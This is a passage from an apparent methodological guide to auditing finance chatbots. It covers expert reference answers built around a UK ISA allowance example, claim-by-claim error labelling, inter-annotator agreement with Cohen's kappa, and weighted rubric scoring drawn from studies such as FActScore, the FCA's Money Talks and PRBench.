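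| Other, such as empty or overlong answers | 6% |

The percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not show what proportion of answers were wrong. Nearly half the errors were in the citations or the code, and in those cases the answer itself may have been right. A consumer audit would treat such errors as much less serious than a wrong figure, but it can only do so if the reference answer separates the two.

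Experts writing reference answers need separate instructions for numbers. In FinLFQA, when GPT-4o wrote its answer first and added the support afterwards, only 38% of the figures in its answers appeared in the references, yet a judge model rated its numerical correctness at 4.4 out of 5. One likely reason is that an answer can include correct intermediate figures that the reference writer left out. An expert should therefore mark which figures an answer must contain. FinLFQA's matching software also accepts any number within 1% of the reference, which is reasonable for a profit margin but would allow an answer of £20,150 for the £20,000 ISA allowance. Legal limits and tax rates should match exactly, while a projection of investment growth needs a range and a list of its assumptions.

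### Who counts as an expert

Writing these answers requires more than a general education. Khatuya and colleagues cite FinQA scores of 91% for financial experts and 51% for members of the general public. FinQA questions mostly require arithmetic and an understanding of company accounts. A question about pension tax also requires current knowledge of a particular country's law.

Eleven people prepared FinLFQA. Six wrote the questions and answers, of whom five had worked or interned in finance and one was a finance graduate student. Three others with finance experience checked the work, and two graduate students in computing and data science wrote the programs. That team is reasonable for comparing company accounts, but for consumer advice the auditor should look for people who hold the relevant qualification in the country concerned and currently handle such cases, such as a tax adviser for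 tax questions and a debt counsellor for debt questions. Which? divided its marking this way, with a pensions expert marking the pension answers and a savings expert marking the savings answers. The chatbot's developers can supply information but should not approve the reference answers.

A second expert should then review each reference answer. In FinLFQA, the checkers confirmed that the first writer's answer was clear, well supported and fully derivable from the reports. This is quick, but a reviewer who has read a plausible answer may overlook what it leaves out. It is safer for the second expert to answer the question independently, assuming the same date and country, before seeing the first answer. This costs roughly twice as much, so an auditor with a limited budget could reserve it for questions where a mistake would be expensive and for a random sample of the rest.

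When the two experts disagree, they should first check the official source, which will often show that one of them misremembered a rule. If both are right on different readings of the question, they can reword it, or write a separate answer for each reading and require the chatbot to ask which one applies. Where the law is unsettled, the reference answer should include that as a required fact.

When experts differ on a matter of judgement, the reference answer should include both views. One adviser may tell a client with a spare £5,000 to overpay the mortgage and another may tell the same client to invest it, and both can be right, depending on the client's attitude to risk. The reference should then accept either course and require the considerations that both advisers used, such as the mortgage rate and any early repayment charge. A third expert can decide whether a disagreement is a matter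 of judgement, but should not choose one view just to produce a single answer. If the experts can't agree even on the considerations, the question is unfit for scoring and the auditor should drop it before seeing the chatbot's answer.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Experts make mistakes even when their work is reviewed. Khatuya and colleagues examined 100 FinQA questions that their system had apparently failed. In 7% of these, the question or the reference answer was incorrect, incomplete or ambiguous. The system had retrieved the wrong facts in 9% and made errors of logic in the rest.

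Faulty reference answers account for 7% of the 100 failures. The system scored 75.3% on the FinQA test set, so if those failures are typical, faulty references explain about 1.7 percentage points of the 24.7% marked wrong. They would matter far more for a better system. If its true score were near 95%, they could make up about a quarter of its apparent errors.

The true number of faulty references may also be higher, because the review looked only at questions where the system and the reference disagreed, so it would have missed any mistake they shared. Some of the "logical" errors are debatable too. One question asked for the variation in a company's lease obligations, which fell from $148 million in 2011 to $124 million in 2012. The system answered −24 and the reference had 24, so the answer counted as a failure. A financial adviser would accept "down by $24 million", and a list of acceptable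 alternatives would have prevented the dispute.

The auditor should recheck the reference answers for the questions the chatbot failed and for a random sample of those it passed. Rechecking only the failures could raise the chatbot's score but never lower it. The auditor should also hide from the experts which answer came from the chatbot, and regrade the base model's answers against every corrected reference.

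### A worked example: the £25,000 ISA allowance

The testers in Which?'s *Can you trust AI* deliberately put a wrong figure in the question "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" To write the reference answer, an expert starts with the current rules. The British government's guide *Individual Savings Accounts* gives a maximum of £20,000 for the 2026 to 2027 tax year. Savers can put the whole sum in one account or split it between several, and the tax year runs from 6 April to 5 April, according to its companion page, *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)*. At most £4,000 of the allowance can go into a Lifetime ISA, an account for a first home or later life that savers must open before they turn 40. The overall limit has been £20,000 since April 2017, according to Royal London's *What is an ISA?*, so £25,000 was not the previous year's limit either.

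Announced changes need more care, because this rule nearly changed:

1. In November 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, gave details in *Tax free savings newsletter 19 November 2025* (2025) of a £12,000 limit on what people under 65 could pay into cash ISAs each year.
2. The government factsheet *ISA reform 2027* (2026) of 23 June 2026 set the start date at 6 April 2027 and kept the overall limit at £20,000.
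3. On 28 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, scrapped the cut, as Investment Week's *Budget 26* (2026) reported. The government also dropped a related charge on cash interest in stocks and shares ISAs, according to Thomas, in *Stocks and shares Isa cash interest tax cancelled in Autumn Budget 2026*.
4. Financial News' *HMRC drops under-65 cash Isa cut* (2026) reported HMRC's confirmation on 23 November.

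An expert who wrote the reference in July 2026 could reasonably have required a warning about the £12,000 limit. By November, after the limit was cancelled, graders using that reference would have failed correct answers and passed outdated ones. Before the cancellation, Fidelity had fairly criticised an AI assistant for treating the limit as speculation, because the government had confirmed it. Secondary guides can also be wrong. LITRG's *Individual savings accounts (ISAs)*, from a British tax charity's reform group, dated the limit to April 2026, a year too early. A reference should therefore record whether each rule is in force, only announced or cancelled, and cite the official page for it. An expert can learn of the cancellation from press reports, but the signed reference should cite HMRC's notice.

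A good answer to the question could read:

> The ISA allowance is £20,000 for the 2026–27 tax year, not £25,000, and it covers all your ISAs combined. If you have £25,000, you could put up to £20,000 into ISAs by 5 April 2027, minus anything you have already paid in since 6 April 2026. You could keep the rest in an ordinary savings account until you get a new allowance on 6 April 2027. Cash suits money you may need within a few years, while investments suit money you can leave for longer and can afford to see fall in value. When do you expect to need the money? Do you have any expensive debts, or no emergency savings?

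Graders would mark against the separate parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | United Kingdom; residents aged 18 or over |
| Required facts | The allowance is £20,000, not £25,000. It applies to all the user's ISAs together. The choice between cash and investments depends on when the user needs the money and how much risk they can take. |
| Acceptable alternatives | Keep the extra £5,000 in ordinary savings or invest it outside an ISA; give it to a partner to pay into their own ISA; pay off expensive debt first; ask whether the user meant £20,000 before advising further |
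| Facts to ask for | The amount already paid into ISAs this tax year, when the user needs the money, and their debts and emergency savings. Explaining how each affects the answer is also acceptable. |
| Required only if the answer raises the subject | The £4,000 limit and the age rule for Lifetime ISAs; the cancellation of the £12,000 cash limit |
| Factual errors to look for | An allowance of £25,000; a £12,000 cash limit from April 2027; unused allowance that carries over to the next year |
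| Sources | *Individual Savings Accounts* and *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)* for the current rules; HMRC's notice for the cancellation |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026 |
| Expiry date | 5 April 2027, or the day of any earlier change to the rules |

Two of these entries rest on details that the official guides leave unclear or cover only briefly. Partners each have their own £20,000 allowance, as Legal & General points out, but they can't hold an ISA jointly, so an account that uses one partner's allowance has to be in that partner's name. Savers lose any allowance they haven't used by the end of the tax year, according to Which?'s *Could this cash Isa hack earn you the best rates* (2018, updated for 2026–27).

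The reference gives no tax rate for interest on the extra £5,000 because the rate depends on the saver's other income and, as Shoffman (2026) reports in *Autumn Budget 2026*, tax on savings is going up. If a chatbot gives a rate, the grader has to check it against the rules on the day of the test. The October Budget also introduced a "Starter" ISA, so an expert should check before April whether its rules affect the reference. The reference expires on 5 April because the official guide gives the £20,000 limit only for 2026 to 2027, though the limit may well stay the same in the next tax year.

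## Marking each claim in an answer

A chatbot can get the ISA rules right in one sentence and invent the user's tax band in the next. A single mark for the whole answer can't record both, so annotators split each answer into claims and give each claim one label.

### Where the method comes from

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced this kind of scoring for long chatbot answers, building on earlier work that divided summaries into small units of content. They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and annotators corrected the list. Other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia and marked it Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. The score for one answer is

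$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{supported facts}}{\text{all facts in the answer}}$$

and a model's score is the average over all the answers it did not refuse to give. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts, which is the main reason for marking units smaller than a sentence.

The method assumes that the source settles every fact beyond debate and never contradicts itself, and that all facts matter equally. These assumptions roughly hold for biographies but not for answers about money. Misstating an allowance matters far more than misstating its start date, and much financial advice is neither true nor false. The score also favours short answers because it doesn't count omissions.

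Later methods keep the same basic procedure but fix parts of it. SAFE, as summarised in *ElementCheck* (2026), searches the web for each fact instead of relying on Wikipedia. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) scores only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates the core of a claim from its dates and conditions.

One remaining weakness is that true statements earn credit even when they are irrelevant, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026). One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, wrote that it had no information about him and described garden designers in general. Its answer scored 0.93 on a factuality measure with a maximum just below 1. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the VeriScores of models that wrote long answers by 4 to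 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions.

The second weakness is that a true claim gets the same mark as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. Two of the paper's authors checked 300 claims by hand. When they agreed, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. An audit that treats every rejected claim as false would therefore overstate the chatbot's errors, so audits need separate labels for "unsupported" and "factual error".

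### Splitting the answer into claims

Annotators first set aside greetings, questions, recommendations and anything else that isn't a claim. They also set aside examples and hypothetical cases. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that counting these as facts can penalise a model unfairly. Experts separately grade a recommendation such as "Put the money in cash", but annotators mark the reason given for it ("because cash ISAs always beat inflation") as a claim.

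*VeriFastScore* (2025) adopts VeriScore's definition of a checkable claim as one that describes a single event or state, along with the details needed to identify it. In finance, those details are usually the tax year, the country, the type of account and any eligibility conditions.

Each claim also has to make sense on its own. *WildClaims* (2025) gives the example "It was released in 2010", which means little until the reader knows that "it" is the first iPad. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) allows a pronoun or abbreviation to be replaced only if the full form appears in the question or context, and its process stops if the sentence still has several reasonable readings. Human annotators should also stop there and note the ambiguity, because choosing a reading would add information that the chatbot did not give.

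Dates and conditions are harder to handle. "In 2026–27, UK adults can pay up to £20,000 into ISAs" has a core (the £20,000 limit) and three qualifiers (the year, the country and the age). TriQua marks the core and each qualifier separately and gives partial credit. On 157 biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when it marked each claim as a whole. But on short claims with the evidence supplied, checking the whole claim worked better than splitting it, partly because a split claim failed if even one part was wrongly rejected.

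Partial credit suits a finance audit poorly, because a wrong year can mislead a saver even when the amount is right.

 Annotators should therefore mark the whole claim as an error and note which part is wrong.

Before marking starts, a second person should check the list of claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) suggests three tests: the answer must imply every claim on the list, the list must cover everything checkable in the answer, and no claim may lose context that would change the verdict. This check is worth the time because lists vary. Annotators for FActScore split 18% of the machine-generated facts further and merged 34%. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the lists matched for fewer than half of them. Both annotators then mark the same final list, with repeated claims counted once.

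### Choosing one label

Annotators need the full conversation, any documents supplied to the chatbot, the reference answer and a list of authoritative outside sources. For each claim, they work through these questions and stop at the first label they reach:

1. Is the claim about the user, the conversation or a supplied document? If not, go to question 3.
2. Does that material contain the claim or necessarily imply it? If not, the label is *hallucinated context*. If so, go to question 5.
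3. Does an authoritative source valid on the date of the question contradict the claim? If so, the label is *factual error*.
4. Does the reference answer or an authoritative source support it? If not, the label is *unsupported claim*.
5. Does the claim match something in the reference answer that a good reply needs, such as a required fact, an acceptable alternative or a fact to ask for? If so, the label is *correct and needed*. If not, it is *extraneous*.

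After marking the last claim, annotators check the answer for each required fact and record an *omission* for any that is missing. A fact counts as present if the answer conveys its meaning, even in different wording.

The question about the user comes first because no outside source can answer it. An annotator who started with official websites would probably label "you are a higher-rate taxpayer" as unsupported rather than as made up by the chatbot. If an official source contradicts the reference answer, the annotator should ask the experts to check the reference before marking any more answers against it.

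The answer to question 4 depends on which sources people search. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about lesser-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. In the later study by Amatya and colleagues, checking claims against only the subject's Wikipedia article instead of searching the web lowered scores for long biographies by about 20 points. The marking guide should therefore name the sources to search and set a time limit, perhaps ten minutes per claim.

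### Why "extra" needs dividing

A single label for added material can hide how much was added. Porwal and colleagues labeled 37.75% of their fine-tuned model's answers "correct + extra details", which matches 37 out of 98, although the paper describes a test set of 140. Some of the additions were long. Of all the answers, 18.4% exceeded 123 words, while none of the expected answers did.

In one example, the model correctly answered that users could fine-tune the library's models on their own data. It then added that this can take a lot of computing power and can greatly improve performance. Those additions are harmless, but they would get the same label if they were false.

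The percentages say little about finance, since they come from software questions that GPT-4 marked, but the problem with the label does carry over. Suppose a chatbot answers the ISA question correctly and then adds one of these sentences:

| Added sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| "You can't hold an ISA jointly with your partner." | Extraneous |
| "Savers who pay in monthly worry less about the market." | Unsupported, if no source covers it |
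| "Your existing cash ISA already contains £8,000." | Hallucinated context, if the user never said so |
| "You can carry unused allowance into next year." | Factual error |

A grader who does not check the additions could mark all four answers "correct + extra details". The first sentence only wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but the last could cause a saver to lose part of this year's allowance.

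### Hard cases

**A true claim may be missing from the reference answer.** The reference for the ISA question does not mention the "Starter" ISA announced in October 2026, but a chatbot might. This omission does not mean the reference contradicts the claim, so the annotator checks an official source. If the source supports the claim, the annotator marks it as extraneous. If the experts decide that every good answer needs the claim, they add it to the reference, and annotators re-mark all the answers, including the base model's.

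**Rounded figures** need a rule for each kind of number. The £20,000 limit has applied since April 2017, so "for nearly ten years" is a fair description in December 2026. "Just over £20,000" is an error because the legal limit is exactly £20,000. "About £20,000" is vague but gives the right figure, and the guide should state whether to accept it.

**Hedging** does not change a claim's label. "I think the allowance is £25,000" is still a factual error, but the annotator ticks a box to show that the chatbot expressed doubt, which experts later consider when they rate the harm. A claim like "The allowance may change in future" is almost impossible to get wrong and is usually extraneous.

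Reasonable assumptions become hallucinated context when a chatbot states them as facts. For example, "you won't need this money for five years" is invented if the user never mentioned timing, even though it is true of many people who ask about investing. The chatbot can state an assumption as a condition, as in "if you won't need this money for five years" or "assuming you live in the UK". Annotators should accept a fact the user didn't state only when the question makes no sense without it.

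Annotators mark **conditional advice** as a single claim. "If you're under 40, you can open a Lifetime ISA" is a claim about the rules, not about the user's age. Without the condition, "you can open a Lifetime ISA" is harder to label because "you" can mean this user or savers in general. A workable rule is to read such a sentence as a general statement unless it mentions a personal detail. Under that rule, this one is a factual error because it is false for anyone aged 40 or over, and the annotator notes the missing condition.

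**One false premise can invalidate many later claims.** Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *FinTradeBench*, asked four leading models whether the fall in NVIDIA's share price in July 2025 was a buying opportunity. There had been no such fall, but three of the models accepted the premise and recommended buying.

FActScore's annotators marked a claim as irrelevant if it depended on an unsupported one. That avoids counting one mistake several times, but it hides how far the mistake spread. An audit can record both the original mistake and its spread by labelling each claim on its own truth and noting which earlier claim it rests on. If a chatbot accepts the £25,000 allowance and adds that a saver who has paid in £10,000 has £15,000 left, the second claim is false even though the subtraction is right. The annotator marks it as a second factual error and links it to the first, so the results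 can show two false claims from one mistake.

### A labelled answer to the ISA question

Suppose a chatbot gives this invented answer to "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?"

> As a higher-rate taxpayer, you should use your full £25,000 ISA allowance this tax year. It covers all your ISAs together, and anything you've paid in since 6 April counts towards it. Cash suits money you may need within a few years, while investments suit money you can leave for longer. The choice also depends on how much risk you can take, and on your debts and emergency savings. You can't hold an ISA jointly. Most savers who split their allowance equally between cash and shares are happy with the result.

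The recommendation to use the full allowance is not a claim, so annotators set it aside. That leaves ten claims:

| | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user is a higher-rate taxpayer. | Hallucinated context |
| 2 | The ISA allowance for 2026–27 is £25,000. | Factual error |
| 3 | The allowance covers all the user's ISAs together. | Correct and needed |
| 4 | Payments since 6 April 2026 count towards the allowance. | Correct and needed |
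| 5 | Cash suits money the user may need within a few years. | Correct and needed |
| 6 | Investments suit money the user can leave for longer. | Correct and needed |
| 7 | The choice depends on how much risk the user can take. | Correct and needed |
| 8 | The choice depends on the user's debts and emergency savings. | Correct and needed |
| 9 | Two people can't hold an ISA jointly. | Extraneous |
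| 10 | Most savers who split their allowance equally are happy with the result. | Unsupported claim |
| – | The allowance is £20,000, not £25,000. | Omission |

Claims 3 to 9 of the ten are true, which gives a score of 70%. But a saver who followed the answer would try to pay in £5,000 more than the rules allow. The score covers only claims made in the answer, so the missing correction does not lower it. Adding ten true claims about the history of ISAs would raise the score to 85% without making the answer more useful to the saver.

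The factual error and the omission come from the same mistake, so annotators keep both labels but link them.

### What to record on the form

FinTradeBench, a set of 1,400 questions about large companies listed in the US, offers useful models for a marking form. While building it, Agrawal and colleagues compared the figures in draft answers with stored financial data and labelled each figure "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". Like questions 3 and 4 above, these labels distinguish claims that lack evidence from claims that are false.

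A reviewer then screened the answers for six serious faults: the wrong company, the wrong period, unsupported material claims, a conclusion that conflicts with the evidence, an incomplete answer and an answer that breaks off. An unsupported material claim is an important statement that the available evidence does not support. Answers containing one had to be regenerated or, in unclear cases, passed to a financial expert. The form does not define "material", but a claim could count as material if correcting or removing it would change what the reader does.

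Because of the screening, the team regenerated 42 of the 1,400 answers, or 3%. The reviewer, a doctoral student in computer science, was looking only for catastrophic failures, so this figure is not an error rate for claims.

For a smaller set of 403 questions, a financial expert filled in a more detailed form about each question, its reference answer and its evidence. The expert could accept the item, accept it with a minor edit, exclude it or mark it "needs adjudication". The expert also had to name the type of any fatal flaw.

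These forms cover whole answers or questions, so a claim-level audit needs more detail. Each claim should have its own row, with:

- the wording of the claim and its label
- the source checked, with its date
- whether the chatbot hedged
- whether the claim is material
- the number of any earlier claim it rests on
- a "needs adjudication" box, so that annotators don't have to guess.

The form should not show whether the answer came from the fine-tuned chatbot or its base model.

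### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two annotators often give the same claim different labels, the results depend on who did the marking. To measure this, both mark the same claims separately, without discussing them. Suppose they mark 200 claims, and "flagging" a claim means labelling it a factual error, hallucinated context or unsupported:

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator does not flag |
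|---|---|---|
| **First annotator flags** | 30 | 10 |
| **First annotator does not flag** | 10 | 150 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 claims, or 90%. But most claims are sound, so two people who flagged claims at random would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator flags 40 claims, or 20%. By chance, both would flag 4% of the claims (0.2 × 0.2) and neither would flag 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so $p_e$ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

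The correction matters most when faults are rare. If both annotators flagged the same 2 claims, each flagged 5 others alone, and neither flagged the remaining 188, they would agree on 95% of claims, but kappa would be only 0.26. Two annotators can therefore have high raw agreement even if they rarely flag the same claims.

Published rates of agreement between annotators vary widely. The two annotators in the study by Amatya and colleagues agreed on 78% of claims, with a kappa of 0.50. FActScore's annotators agreed on 90% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. The FActScore paper doesn't report a kappa, but it would be about 0.82 if both annotators used the three labels in the published proportions.

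Auditors should also calculate kappa for the full set of labels, where $p_e$ is the sum of the chance agreement on each label. Two annotators may agree that a claim is faulty but disagree over whether it is a factual error or unsupported, which suggests they searched different sources. Kappa doesn't measure whether a label is correct, and two annotators who share a misunderstanding of a tax rule will agree perfectly.

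### Settling disagreements and revising the guide

In the example above, the annotators disagree on 20 claims. Each flagged 20% of the claims, but the final figure could be from 15% to 25%, depending on how those 20 are settled.

The annotators should first recheck their own labels for mistakes. Min and colleagues found that simple mistakes caused 21% of the disagreements between their annotators. About 70% were open to debate because annotators read the fact differently, disagreed over what the source implied, applied different standards of strictness, or were judging something subjective. More careful reading would not have settled those disagreements, so the guide needs a rule for handling them.

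A third person with the relevant financial expertise then decides the remaining cases. This adjudicator sees the claim, both labels, the reasons and the sources, but not who gave which label. If the evidence doesn't settle a case, the adjudicator can choose "unsupported" as the final label. The auditor keeps the original labels and calculates kappa from them, because agreement reached after discussion doesn't show how reliably people can apply the guide on their own.

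Each decision that could affect other claims becomes a rule in the guide, with an example. If the adjudicator accepts "about £20,000" for the ISA allowance, for instance, annotators need to apply that to every answer, including those they have already marked.

It takes less work to find these problems in a pilot, using answers that will not count towards the results. The annotators mark a small batch, settle their disagreements, revise the guide and then mark a fresh batch. Using the same batch again would partly test whether they remember the discussion. If kappa is still low for one label, the label's definition probably needs more work, or the annotators need more training in that area of finance.

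## Grading open-ended answers against expert criteria

Suppose a user owes £3,000 on a credit card at 24% interest and asks which ISA to open. The chatbot describes three accounts correctly, recommends one, and adds in its last sentence that paying off expensive debt is often sensible. Annotators would find no false claim and no omission, because the answer mentions debt. A debt adviser would still call it a poor answer, because the card costs far more than an ISA pays and the answer should have put the debt first.

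Claim labels also provide little information about whether an answer suits the user. Annotators skip recommendations, so an accurate description of a five-year fixed-rate account passes even if the user needs the money for a house deposit next spring. The form does record omissions, but it counts a missing warning about a withdrawal penalty the same as a missing tip. An audit therefore needs to grade the whole answer as well as label its claims.

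### Similarity scores

The cheapest way to grade an answer is to have software measure how closely it resembles the reference. Older measures counted shared words, which penalised any rewording. BERTScore tries to compare meanings. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector, and the software pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. If the reference has m tokens with vectors $x_i$, the answer has n tokens with vectors $y_j$, and all vectors have length 1, then

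$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_j\, x_i^\top y_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \max_i\, x_i^\top y_j \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

R tends to fall when the answer leaves out something in the reference, and P tends to fall when the answer adds something that isn't there. BLEURT is a language model trained on people's ratings of pairs of texts to predict how a person would rate an answer against its reference.

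Similarity scores don't check facts. "You can pay £20,000 into ISAs this year" and "You can pay £25,000 into ISAs this year" differ by one figure, so they get a high similarity score. A correct answer that explains the rule in different words can easily score lower than one with the wrong figure.

### What the scores for Kuvera-8B leave out

Such scores can hide how unevenly a model's training data covers different topics. Kuvera-8B, a personal finance model that Theerthala released in September 2025, was trained on questions from Reddit posts written before June 2023. Filtering left 405,000 distinct questions, from which Theerthala sampled about 19,000. The sample included 5,175 questions on debt and credit, 3,286 on retirement and 3,019 on tax, but only 196 on estate planning.

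Language models wrote the answers in stages. They broke down the question, retrieved passages from financial and behavioural texts collected up to February 2025, inferred the user's emotional state, planned a reply and wrote it. At each stage, two models ranked the competing drafts and the pipeline kept the top-ranked one.

Theerthala then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 15,600 of these examples. The paper reports five passes over the data in one place and four in another. The model's loss on separate validation questions was lowest at step 101 of about 220, so more than half the training came later. An auditor would want to know which version the developer released, because long training on unfamiliar facts can damage a model.

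For the similarity test, the same pipeline wrote reference answers to 500 questions that Theerthala had kept out of training:

| Model | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.714 | 0.437 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.714 | 0.439 |
| Mistral, 24B | 0.713 | 0.446 |
| QwQ, 32B | 0.707 | 0.445 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen, 14B | 0.707 | 0.451 |
| Kuvera-8B | 0.700 | 0.460 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.688 | 0.455 |
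| Mistral, 7B | 0.665 | 0.450 |

Theerthala uses BERTScore to measure semantic accuracy and BLEURT to measure fluency, and Kuvera-8B scored highest on BLEURT. But Kuvera-8B, unlike the other models, was trained on thousands of answers from the pipeline that wrote the references, so its lead may only reflect a familiar style. If the pipeline used an outdated tax bracket in both the training data and the references, a model would also gain points for repeating the mistake. The table leaves out the original Qwen3-8B, so readers can't tell from it what fine-tuning changed.

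A second test used 504 newer Reddit questions and no references. Two judge models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, each ranked the eight models' anonymous answers several times, in shuffled order, for accuracy, plausibility and relevance. Answers earned Borda points, from 7 for the best to 0 for the worst. The judges agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.64 (1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated).

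Kuvera-8B ranked fourth for relevance and was close to the leaders for plausibility, but it ranked behind four larger models for accuracy. The two Gemma models had the lowest BLEURT scores but came second and third for accuracy. Although the two tests used different questions, this suggests that BLEURT is a poor guide to whether financial advice is right.

Rankings have a different limitation because they don't measure how often answers are wrong. The top-ranked of eight answers earns 7 points even if all eight contain a wrong tax rule, and the lowest earns 0 even if all eight are correct. In one of Theerthala's examples, an American asked whether to move a whole retirement account at once into a Roth account, from which withdrawals are usually tax-free. Kuvera-8B's answer recommended doing so and included an incorrect instruction to report the move on the tax return as a "non-deductible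 contribution". It still ranked above a smaller model's answer that was merely vague.

Theerthala's analysis of the 504 answers found faults that the scores didn't reflect. Kuvera-8B invented grant programmes and occasionally gave outdated tax brackets. Such errors were most common on tax and insurance and least common on budgeting and debt. The paper doesn't report how many there were, so a bank considering the model couldn't tell whether it invents grants in one answer in 20 or one in 200.

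### The FCA's comparison of human and automatic marks

Staff at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, tested whether automatic scores could replace human ones. In *Money Talks*, Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write simple definitions of 241 financial and economic terms, each with an example. They used three prompt styles with each model, producing six sets of definitions. Two FCA staff marked each set from 1 to 5 on four scales: accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon, and how well the example fitted. Marking accuracy and misinformation separately helps distinguish a definition that leaves something out from one that states something false.

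On average, over 90% of the marks were 4 or 5, but the annexes by Ahmed and colleagues show lower figures on some scales. In one GPT-3.5 set, 72.9% of the marks for jargon were 4 or 5, as were 82.2% of the marks for accuracy in one GPT-4 set.

The automatic measures were a reading-difficulty formula and the similarity between each definition and a human-written one, calculated from sentence vectors. Neither had a meaningful relationship with the total human mark. Similarity was weakly linked to accuracy, with a 0.1 rise in similarity associated with an increase of 1.7 percentage points in the chance of an average accuracy mark of 4 or more. This link may be partly because the markers had also seen the human-written definitions. Average similarity barely differed between the six sets, at 0.64 to 0.67, while the share of high accuracy marks ranged from 82% to 96%.

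The weak correlation is not conclusive by itself, because most marks were near the top of the scale and left little variation for any automatic score to predict. The clear disagreements between the two methods are more informative. Fifteen definitions had very high human marks but were among the least similar to the reference, and some of these covered the term in more detail or from a different angle. Another six had low marks despite high similarity, often because of childish or inappropriate examples. One definition implied that money from a debit card was "magic", though the prompts had asked for language suited to an eight-year-old.

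Human scoring on a scale has problems too. Several markers found it hard to score consistently and called the task subjective, even though they were marking short definitions. If one marker gives an answer 3 for accuracy and another gives it 4, the scores don't show what they disagreed about. The scores also don't show whether a reader would make a good choice, which the FCA tested in a separate experiment.

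### How a rubric works

A rubric replaces a general 1-to-5 rating with a list of specific yes-or-no questions for the grader. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set for finance and law, with 1,100 tasks and accompanying rubrics written by 182 professionals. The 600 finance tasks have 10,264 criteria, with a median of 16 per task. The writers of the finance tasks had a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts, or at least six years' experience.

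Each criterion has a nonzero weight from −10 to +10. Experts first choose one of six levels of importance and then a number within it. Weights of 8 to 10 are for content the answer fails without, 4 to 7 for content that makes it materially better, and 1 to 3 for useful extras. Negative weights follow the same pattern, from minor irrelevance at −1 to errors at −10 that make the answer invalid or harmful. One sample criterion deducts points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code, which covers company spin-offs, in answer to an unrelated question.

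Experts should write criteria that each test one thing and that a grader can apply without outside information. For example, "States that the 2026–27 ISA allowance is £20,000" is better than "States the correct ISA allowance", which requires the grader to know the allowance. The criteria also should not overlap, or the chatbot will lose points twice for one mistake.

That last rule needs care in a consumer audit. If the only criterion about the allowance rewards stating £20,000, an answer that omits the figure loses the same number of points as one that confidently gives £25,000, though the second is more dangerous. Adding a negative criterion for stating a wrong allowance is reasonable, even though an answer that states one will then lose points under both criteria.

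Each finance criterion also belongs to one of seven categories: financial accuracy, transparent working, handling uncertainty, practical usefulness, disclosure of risks and regulation, supplemental insight, and following instructions. Scoring these separately can reveal weaknesses that don't show in the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro was outside the top four overall but did very well at following instructions. At a finer level, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34 on planning and compliance for international corporate tax, while the best model scored 0.76. For a savings chatbot, handling uncertainty may be the most revealing category because it includes whether the chatbot states its assumptions or asks for missing facts.

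### Working out a score

An invented rubric for the £25,000 ISA question could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States that the 2026–27 ISA allowance is £20,000, not £25,000 | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that the choice between cash and investments depends on when the user needs the money | +8 | No |
| States that the allowance covers all the user's ISAs together | +5 | Yes |
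| Raises debts or emergency savings | +3 | Yes |
| States a fact about the user's income or tax band that the user did not give | −6 | Yes |

PRBench's formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, including negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive weights:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i} = \frac{10 + 5 + 3 - 6}{10 + 8 + 5 + 3} = \frac{12}{26} \approx 0.46$$

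Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A single answer can score below zero. A model's overall score is the average across all questions, set to zero if negative.

For its category scores, PRBench uses a different formula, because some categories have only negative criteria for a given question and the first formula would then divide by zero. It subtracts the lowest possible total from both the top and the bottom:

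$$\tilde{s} = \frac{12 - (-6)}{26 - (-6)} = \frac{18}{32} \approx 0.56$$

The same answer scores 0.46 or 0.56 depending on the formula. Under the second, a blank reply would score 6/32, or 0.19, for avoiding the invented fact. A chatbot that often refuses to answer will therefore score higher under the second formula, so auditors should choose a formula before grading starts and use it for the base model too.

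Neither figure is an error rate, because a score of 0.46 can come from false statements, omissions or both. The claim labels are needed to tell which.

### What PRBench found

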